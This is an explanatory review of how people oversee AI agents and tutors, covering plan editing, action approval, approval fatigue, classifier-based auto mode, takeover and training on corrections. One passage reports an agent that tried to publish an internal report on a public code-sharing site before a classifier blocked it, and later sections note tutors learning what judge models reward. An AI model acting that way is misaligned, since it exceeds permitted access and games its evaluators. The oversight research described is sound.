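*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental Microsoft system for supervising agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. When a user makes a request, the system asks about anything that seems unclear and then shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or describe a change in chat, and the agents start work only after the user accepts the plan.

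The agent might plan to open the latest quiz results, pick every student who scored below half on brackets, write the worksheets and email them. The teacher may know that two of the zeros belong to absent students, and can add a step that leaves those students out. Adding the step takes a few seconds before the work starts, but the mistake would be awkward to correct after the emails have gone.

A reviewer can miss a fault in a plan or change something that would have worked. Even a sound plan can lead to a bad result, because it doesn't show exactly what the agent will do at each step.

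*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5 and used simulated tools, so no money moved. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into a single action. One group could only watch. The others could edit the plan, check and change each action, or do both. The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

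| Task | Watched only | Edited the plan | Checked actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed plan) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking (good plan) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
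| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages could be due to chance, but two of the tasks clearly show how editing can help or hurt. The currency task required two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. Participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two, yet the agent still failed at least 87% of the time.

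In the alarm task, the user wanted a 7:30 alarm every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8 p.m. The plan was already correct. When people could edit it but not check the actions, the agent's success rate fell from 95% to 75%. After He and colleagues excluded the plans that editing had made worse, the rate was 94%, so the edits probably caused the fall.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan worked 78% of the time. But at least 80% of these participants also trusted the currency plan, which never worked for them. Being able to edit plans didn't make people better at judging them, but it made the work more demanding and frustrating and lowered their confidence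 in the plans.

The experiment may overstate the harm from editing, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the rule of one action per step made it easy to break a plan by accident. But He and colleagues excluded four participants who had each produced more than three poor plans, which would make editing look safer than it was.

A bigger limitation is that the participants weren't doing their own tasks. They could look for faults, but they had no private knowledge to add, like the teacher's knowledge of who was absent. People working on their own projects seem to be fussier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Users may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the replacement plans worked better.

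### Approving risky actions

An agent can also pause and show the person the command it is about to run or the button it is about to click. Usually the person can only approve or reject the action.

The main design choice is which actions need approval. In *Magentic-UI*, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll without asking, but must always ask before uploading a file. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so a second LLM judges whether each click needs approval. With similar rules, the teacher's agent would read the quiz results freely but ask before sending the emails.

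Approval can block a bad action but can't add a missing one. Participants who only checked actions never rescued the currency task because the agent left out the exchange, so it never came up for approval. Checking helped more with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, the clearest benefit of checking actions in the experiment. The agent still failed about three-quarters of the time, even though people could reject the wrong itinerary.

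People also get used to approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and says that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe.

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

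Anthropic tested its "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, a program called a classifier judges each action in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Readers can calculate from the company's figures how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

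If every command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the person would have added about half a percentage point. The person might add even less in practice, because people who know that a program is also checking may take less care.

The testers had little reason to worry about a codebase that wasn't theirs, so developers protecting their own work would probably catch more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less. It doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test, so the spoil rate is unknown.

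Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier can block an agent's actions. When it does, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent can go back to asking for approval each time. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do. A person who sees only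 cases like this has far fewer decisions to make and more reason to think about each one. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Pausing and taking over

Someone who takes over from an agent can do the difficult part and then hand the task back. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that works this way. The agent highlights where it will click or type next, explains why, and goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds. The user can pause it at any point, take a few steps and press "resume", and the agent continues with a record of what the user did. In one example, the agent couldn't find a forum about space. The user opened the forum, and the agent then found the right post and finished the task.

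The researchers tested the extension on 27 web tasks with two models.

| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

With GPT-4o, the person and the agent together did better than either did alone, and the person took only 15% of the steps. With the much weaker Llama model, the two together did worse than the person alone, and the person had to take nearly half the steps.

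These results come from three real people, but all three were authors on the paper. They knew the extension well and presumably wanted it to succeed. The pair also beat a person working alone by fewer than two of the 27 tasks. Its advantage over GPT-4o alone is too large to dismiss in this way, but ordinary users might not match it.

Counting steps also understates the person's effort, because they have to watch every suggestion to interrupt a bad one within five seconds. Huq and colleagues didn't report how long the tasks took, so it's unclear whether working with the agent saved any time.

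Taking over probably works best when the failure is easy to see. The authors mostly stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. If the teacher's agent read the wrong column of the quiz results, every click could look normal, so the teacher would have no reason to pause it and might find the mistake only when a parent replied.

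Some people may also find it easier to do a step than to explain it. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, people who checked the agent's actions specified an action themselves 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times.

Most systems make the person and the agent take turns. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) compares turn-taking with sessions in which neither has to wait for the other. It recruited people with relevant skills or a current need, such as a trip to plan, data to analyse or a literature review to write, so they were more like ordinary users than online workers doing tasks set by someone else. However, every participant took turns first and worked without turns second, so practice or tiredness could affect the result. Participants also rated the outcomes themselves, which is more suitable for a travel plan than for a data analysis, where they might not notice an error.

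### When an agent should ask

An agent can also stop and ask a question, so the person doesn't have to watch for the right moment to step in. But the agent may ask too often, or fail to detect that it needs help.

Sometimes the agent lacks information. A teacher who says "struggling with brackets" could mean scoring below half or doing worse than last month, and a more capable model wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. At other times the agent lacks ability, such as when it can't work out how to compare two quizzes of different difficulty. Asking the teacher then helps only if the teacher knows how to compare them, and a better model or another attempt might solve the problem without interrupting anyone.

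Let *p*₁ be the chance of success if the agent carries on without asking, *p*₂ the chance if it asks, *L* the cost of failure and *C* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of correctly guessing what the teacher means by "struggling", and a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of the teacher's time. If an answer raised the chance to 95%, asking would save 7.5 minutes on average, more than the two minutes the interruption would take. If the question were about a statistical method that the teacher barely knows, the answer might raise the chance only to 72%. Asking would then save an average of 36 seconds, so the agent should try something else first. These numbers are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them.

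*Magentic-UI* uses a simpler rule. The agent may ask about an unclear request, but if it gets stuck, it should try everything else before asking for help. The researchers tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of problems that can require searching the web, writing code and reading files. The agent ran on GPT-4o and an LLM simulated the user, so none of the results in this table come from real people.

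| Set-up | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| With a more capable model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With an equally capable model that had a written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

Extra information appears to have helped more than extra ability, but the human-written solution plans often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it, and report that it revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks in which the agent gave the final answer. In another 18% of tasks, the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. Those answers could account for most of the 21.6-point gain. Counting only requests for help also understates the simulated user's role, because it gave feedback on the agent's plans too.

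A separate study with 12 real users looked at how they used the features. It was qualitative, so it can't confirm these gains.

The agent also asked for help far too rarely. Working alone, it got about 70% of the questions wrong, yet it asked for help on at most 10%. GAIA gives no signal when an answer is wrong, so the agent often can't tell that it has failed. But in a set of web games that reveal a password only when the player succeeds, it revised its plan in 53% of tasks, about as often as it failed. Giving an agent a clear test of success may therefore improve its requests for help more than telling it to ask more often.

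A long run can be another warning sign. In a set of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful runs 237. A system could alert the user to unusually long runs, but this would miss quick, confident mistakes.

We can learn little from these tests about requests that leave out something important, because each GAIA question has a single correct answer. A better test would remove a necessary detail from some requests and leave others complete. The agent should ask about the missing details but not ask questions when the request is complete. The clarifying questions in *Is That Clear?* didn't help people notice errors, but good questions could still prevent some errors.

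### How users change with experience

As people get used to a coding agent, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. The best field data come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%.

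These figures are consistent with users moving from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one before it runs, but someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. The figures also don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

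Growing trust is only one possible reason for the change. Claude Code originally required users to approve every action by default, and according to the study, some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. The Decoder adds that experienced users may set more ambitious tasks and that the product kept improving. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data.

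AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog summary of the study, reports that the agent also pauses on its own to ask for clarification, about twice as often as people interrupt it. If so, the quality of the agent's questions may matter at least as much as the user's alertness. But the GAIA results show that frequent questions aren't necessarily the right ones.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules to allow certain commands without approval, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. A system that asks for approval too often can therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks only about serious risks.

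### Longer tasks and too many approvals

Approving every step becomes less practical as agents take on longer jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

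Suppose an agent asks for approval once for every ten minutes the work would take a person. A one-hour task needs 6 approvals, and a 27-hour task needs 162. At 30 seconds each, the 162 approvals take 81 minutes, which is short compared with 27 hours of work. Attention is the bigger problem, because the person would reach the fiftieth request less than a third of the way through, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after that many. If time horizons keep doubling at the same rate, the longest tasks will need about ten times as many approvals a year from now.

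The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If that also applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours would mean about 70 approvals in this example.

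A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and the agent may finish much sooner than a person would. Requests for approval would then come faster, or when nobody is there to answer. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight and has finished code ready for review in the morning. An agent that had to wait for approval at 2 a.m. would sit idle for most of the night.

For long tasks, people could instead review the plan, any action the agent can't undo, and the finished work. The teacher would make a few decisions, and could check all the emails together before they went out. The final check would still matter even if the plan was perfect. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent almost never succeeded with a poor plan, and it still got the wrong result about a third of the time with a perfect one.

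## Making corrections last: rubrics, stored guidance and training

When a person edits an agent's plan or an AI tutor's message, the correction usually helps only that job or conversation. For example, the human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* edited many of LearnLM's drafts, but the model's prompt for the next student contained nothing from those edits.

A developer can make a correction last by adding it to the model's instructions, storing it where the model can look it up, or training the model on it. Each method can apply an expert's work to many more cases, but it spreads a mistaken correction just as widely as a good one. Most of the evidence comes from grading, fraud checks and simulated students, so it's a weak guide to what real students would learn.

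### What an hour of expert time can buy

Suppose an AI tutor wrongly objects to 20% of correct steps like dividing both sides of 3(x + 2) = 18 by 3 first. A teacher who spends 30 seconds reading each of its messages about these steps can check 120 in an hour and fix at most 24 errors.

The teacher could instead spend the hour writing and testing a rule about which steps to accept. Suppose the rule applies to 2,000 steps over the next year, and the tutor would have misjudged 400 of them without it. If the rule fixes 300 of those and spoils 16 of the other 1,600 judgements, the tutor makes 284 more correct judgements, at about 13 seconds of the teacher's time for each. Writing the rule is a better use of the hour than reading messages if the rule applies to more than about 170 steps.

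If a badly worded rule made wrong 20% of the judgements that would otherwise have been right, it would create 320 errors while fixing 300. The teacher wouldn't know unless somebody checked a sample of later messages.

These numbers are invented, but a real course gives an idea of how often students can reuse a checked problem. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python course with 400 practice problems that an LLM wrote and teaching assistants edited. Homework typically required 150 problems per student, which for the 770 students in the analysis comes to roughly 290 uses of each problem on average.

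### Rewriting the rubric

The simplest way to make a correction last is to add it to the prompt or rubric. Researchers have mostly tested this on grading, where they can compare the model's marks with human ones.

*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) presents GradeHITL, a system in which the grading model asks an expert about unclear parts of the rubric. GPT-4o first grades answers that people have already graded. It then writes questions, such as what a technical term means or whether a particular answer satisfies a criterion. The expert gets the questions linked to the least confident grades. The system keeps a reply only if it leads to correct grades on a set of test cases. Finally, the model reviews its mistakes alongside a few of the stored replies and adds rules to the end of the rubric, without changing the experts' original wording.

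The researchers used 1,376 answers that teachers wrote to six questions about how to teach mathematics. They refined the rubrics on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. The table shows results averaged over the six questions. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement with the human graders beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa |
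|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a hand-written prompt | 62% | 0.37 |
| GradeOpt (automatic refinement without an expert) | 79.5% | 0.60 |
| GradeHITL, using randomly chosen replies | 79.5% | 0.63 |
| GradeHITL, using replies chosen by a trained program | 82% | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement came from automatic refinement, which requires graded answers but doesn't require anyone to answer questions. GradeHITL added 2.5 points of accuracy, which means it graded about 7 more of the roughly 275 test answers correctly. When the system picked stored replies at random, accuracy was no higher than without them, so expert advice seems to help only when the system has a good way of finding the relevant piece.

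It's also unclear how much the human contributed. One expert answered some of the questions and an LLM answered the rest, but Li and colleagues don't report how many the expert answered. They also didn't test a version in which the LLM answered all of them, so some of the gain may not have depended on the expert.

*CoTAL*, a method for refining prompts by hand, involves people more heavily. Cohn, T S and colleagues (2025) used it with GPT-4 to score written answers from 175 sixth-graders studying how rainwater runs off different surfaces. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the answers and settled their disagreements. They then gave GPT-4 worked examples, including some answers they had disagreed about, with reasoning that quoted the student and cited the rubric. After trying the prompt on more answers, they added an example to address GPT-4's most persistent error.

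They added only one because, in earlier work, the model had *overfitted* when the prompt contained many examples or very detailed reasoning. An overfitted grader follows its examples too closely and does worse on new answers.

The table shows agreement with the human scores, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The first two rows average the marks for separate parts of an answer.

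| Task | Plain prompt | CoTAL |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules for absorption and run-off | 0.826 | 0.916 |
| Finding errors in a program | 0.567 | 0.706 |
| Judging whether a test of two designs was fair | 0.970 | 0.965 |

On the third task, the number of wrong scores fell from four to two out of 32, but one of the remaining errors was larger.

Cohn and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 94.7% of 550 answers. Their test sets contained only 97 written responses, so the 550 must be separate marks, including part marks and totals. GPT-4 was less accurate on whole responses, giving the wrong total to 10 of 32 on the first task.

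The gain was largest on the second task, but that prompt was already too long for the researchers to add another example after testing it. The improvement must therefore have come from the initial examples and guidelines. The plain prompt also had no examples or reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the value of human corrections from the value of a fuller prompt.

Even a clear correction doesn't always work. One student wrote that the designer should check how other amounts of rain affected her design, but missed that the designer's two tests had used different amounts. GPT-4 gave the answer 3 points out of 4, even though the researchers had discussed this distinction at length and emphasised it in both the rubric and the prompt.

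Two teachers and 23 students also commented on GPT-4's marking of a separate assessment. Sixty-one percent of the students found the marking helpful. Some wanted an example of a better answer, and some a less harsh tone. The teachers wanted the system to alert them when a student needed help. Cohn and colleagues left it to a later study to test changes based on these comments, so the agreement figures reflect corrections by researchers, not by teachers or students.

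Researchers scored all 485 responses across the three tasks and describe the refinement as time-consuming, but do not say how many hours it took. In a follow-up in four classrooms, they returned feedback within hours, whereas human scoring had taken weeks. Reusing the prompt would spread the initial work over more classes.

Experts may not need to answer questions if they have already marked enough work. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) had models revise their own rubrics using 200 human-scored essays per dataset. Models that started from a one-line rubric agreed with human graders at least as well as models using a detailed human-written one. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) applies a similar idea to experts' margin comments on documents. One model predicts the comments, and another revises the rubric where the predictions are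 wrong. Both methods reward agreement with the experts, so a grader who consistently marks down unusual but correct answers would pass that habit on to the rubric.

One partial remedy is to have experts agree on a rubric before a model applies it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which experts refined a model's draft rubric once, and sharing the refined rubric increased agreement among human graders.

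### Storing guidance for later cases

A rubric gets unwieldy if it has to cover every exception. The alternative is to store guidance separately and retrieve only what seems relevant to the current case.

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called ARIA. After making a first judgement, ARIA answers a fixed set of questions about its own reasoning, such as what it has assumed and whether it knows the relevant rules. If it then rates its confidence as moderate or low, it asks an expert for the answer, an explanation or a rule.

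ARIA stores the reply with a date and compares it with similar entries. It can mark an older entry as possibly outdated or superseded, and ask the expert to resolve a contradiction. For each new case, it ranks entries by

*W* × exp(−λ*t*) × *R*

where *W* is 1 for a valid entry, 0 for a superseded one and a set weight for a possibly outdated one. *t* is the time since the entry was last confirmed or changed, λ sets how quickly old entries lose priority, and *R* is their relevance to the case. A sound rule about a rare problem can therefore sink down the ranking simply because nobody has confirmed it lately.

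The main test used 11,846 real cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service. ARIA had to decide whether a user was the same person as someone on a watchlist, which was true in 156 cases. The counts below are calculated from the percentages reported for ARIA with GPT-4o as the underlying model.

| Questions put to experts | Matches found, of 156 | False alarms, of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o without ARIA) | 110 | 4,046 |
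| 50 | 125 | 3,330 |
| 100 | 130 | 3,013 |
| 500 | 135 | 2,560 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 2,308 |
| 3,121 (as many as ARIA wanted) | 147 | 1,386 |

The first 50 questions led to 15 more matches, but going from 500 to 1,000 questions added only 4. Having expert answers mattered more than ARIA's skill at choosing questions. An agent that asked about 1,000 randomly chosen cases still got most of the improvement, finding 134 matches and raising about 2,730 false alarms.

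Explanations helped ARIA more than right answers alone. With 100 questions, a version that could ask only for the right answer found 6 fewer matches and raised about 330 more false alarms than the full version. This makes sense because a reason can apply to later cases that look quite different. Removing the check for contradictions hurt results by a similar amount, but ignoring dates when ranking entries made little difference.

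After 1,000 questions, ARIA still raised about 17 false alarms for every correct match. Because a match normally stops someone from opening an account, people would have to check the flagged cases. Experts take about 12 minutes per case, so reviewing every case, flagged or not, would take roughly 2,370 hours. Answering the 1,000 questions and checking only the flagged cases would take about 690 hours, even if each question also took 12 minutes, which is probably too high. This would save a lot of time, but ARIA would miss 17 real matches.

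ARIA also sorted 13,101 contract clauses into 41 types, and asking an expert 2,000 questions raised its accuracy from 49% to 64%. The expert in that test was an LLM, so the result shows little about human advice.

He and colleagues acknowledge that wrong or inconsistent experts could undermine the system. ARIA stores a mistaken reply as valid and may then mark a correct older rule as superseded, which reduces that rule's weight to zero.

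In tutoring, two teachers can give conflicting advice and both be right. One may want students to expand brackets first because that is this week's lesson, while another lets them divide first. If the system kept only the newer instruction, it would impose one teacher's lesson on the other's class. It would need to record whose students each instruction applies to, and perhaps when it expires.

### Does students' feedback make a tutor better?

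Students use a tutor far more than experts do, so their reactions are an easy source of corrections. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems for Adaptive Learning Using Generative AI*, Tarun, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot they built for a programming topic. Users first fill in a short profile of their experience, goals and preferred style of learning. They can then tag each reply, from "Excellent" to "Terrible", and the system adds the tag to the next prompt.

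Tags didn't improve the replies in the study's test. On about 200 questions, a GPT-based judge gave the version with only the profile 9.81 out of 10 for correctness and 5.43 for adapting to the user. The version with both the profile and tags scored 8.65 and 4.55, and it also scored lower for clarity and readability. Users supplied only 19 tags, so something else about that version may have caused much of the drop. The abstract reports better learning and confidence, but the results include no measure of either.

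The tags are also as ambiguous as a thumbs-down. A student annoyed that the tutor won't give the answer might choose "Terrible", and the model would then treat a good hint as a mistake.

Students don't necessarily learn more from the teaching they prefer. Students in the Brazilian essay trial thought feedback was better when human graders contributed, but their scores didn't rise any further. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), students found an AI tutor more engaging than reading but didn't learn significantly more in the short term.

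Student feedback is still useful for some things. Students are the best judges of whether a message confused them or sounded harsh.

### Training on edits and preferences

Training changes the model, so a correction no longer takes up space in the prompt. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good messages, which could include messages a tutor has edited. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of messages, such as a draft and its edited version, and becomes more likely to write the better one and less likely to write the worse one.

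Either method would also reproduce a reviewer's bad habits. If tutors usually end a line of questioning early, as they often did on Eedi, a model trained on their edits would learn to do the same, whether or not that helps students.

Training a model to imitate human tutors can also make it a much worse tutor. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate human tutors' messages. Its teaching score from a GPT-4o judge fell from 7.20 to 4.73 out of 10. The human messages scored 6.97, so their quality can't explain the whole drop. Perhaps the model learned to be as brief as a human tutor without learning what to leave out. The tutors were crowd workers playing a role, not teachers with their own students.

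Google instead trained LearnLM on examples that included instructions describing how the tutor should teach, so that teachers and developers could later specify their own, according to *LearnLM* (2024). *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that Google also used human preferences between replies to make the model follow such instructions more closely.

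Experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average strength of 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. The last comparison is the most informative about the training, because LearnLM was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. But these are experts' opinions of the teaching and don't show that students learned more.

*TeachLM* (2025) reports that Google first tried to collect training data from tutoring conversations with contractors posing as students, but the data were too noisy to use. Google's team turned instead to artificial conversations made with guidance from education experts. It also found specially trained models expensive to maintain while the underlying models kept improving.

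A written instruction is a good first thing to try, partly because a teacher can delete it if it turns out to be wrong. Removing one bad lesson from a trained model usually means more training, which may also change other behavior.

### Rewarding what students do next

A developer can also train a tutor on how students respond, which avoids relying entirely on reviewers' opinions. Scarlatos and colleagues collected several possible messages for each point in a conversation and gave each a score

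*s* = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*r*

where *y* is the predicted chance that the student's next reply will be correct, *r* is the GPT-4o judge's teaching score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers used 0.5. If two messages differed by more than 0.1, the model learned to prefer the higher-scoring one.

Suppose one message does the expansion for the student and leaves only 18 − 6 to calculate, with *y* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3. Another asks what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies, with *y* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9. The first scores 0.60 and the second 0.75, so the model learns to prefer the second, although the first is more likely to get a correct reply.

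| Source of messages | Predicted correct replies | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama before training | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama imitating human tutors | 47% | 4.73 |
| Llama imitating GPT-4o | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama imitating GPT-4o, then trained on preferences | 65% | 9.37 |

The rise to 65% was measured without real students. The program that predicted students' replies and the judge that scored the teaching also supplied the training signal, so the trained tutor may partly have learned what those two models reward. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

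Rewarding success over a whole conversation doesn't remove this risk. TutorRL, for example, rewards a tutor when simulated students solve the problem and when LLM judges approve of the teaching. Adak and colleagues report that putting more emphasis on immediate success made the tutor give away more solutions.

More realistic simulated students might help. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on individual learners' records. In chess, their simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. They then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. Expert raters found this tutor more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

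However, the simulators may be too easy to teach. Yang and colleagues tested how they responded to advice by checking whether they reached the right answer, not whether the real student had. The chess simulators reached it 91% of the time. Real students ignore or misunderstand good advice, so a tutor trained on simulators that follow it so readily might be poorly prepared for them.

The best evidence from real students comes from the Python course, where Chung and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training or planning guided by rewards) to choose practice problems. All the students had the same chatbot. For a random half, the system estimated each student's progress from their attempts and conversations, then picked the difficulty of the next problem. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

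After five months, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other students on a written exam without AI. The difference was 0.22 for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. The adaptive group completed about as many problems as the other students, but the researchers' analysis suggests that they did better because they spent more time and made more attempts.

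This is solid evidence for using students' behaviour to adjust a tutor, but the system changed which problems students saw, not the chatbot's messages. It doesn't show that training a tutor's messages on students' later success would work as well, and evidence of that kind is rare. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 15 trained the tutor's behaviour, 10 measured learning by real people, and only one met their standard for testing transfer or delayed retention.

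Timing is part of the difficulty. A student's next reply arrives within seconds, but a tutor can improve it just by asking an easier question. An exam months later measures learning much better, but by then the student has read hundreds of messages, and it's hard to tell which messages, or which human corrections to them, helped.
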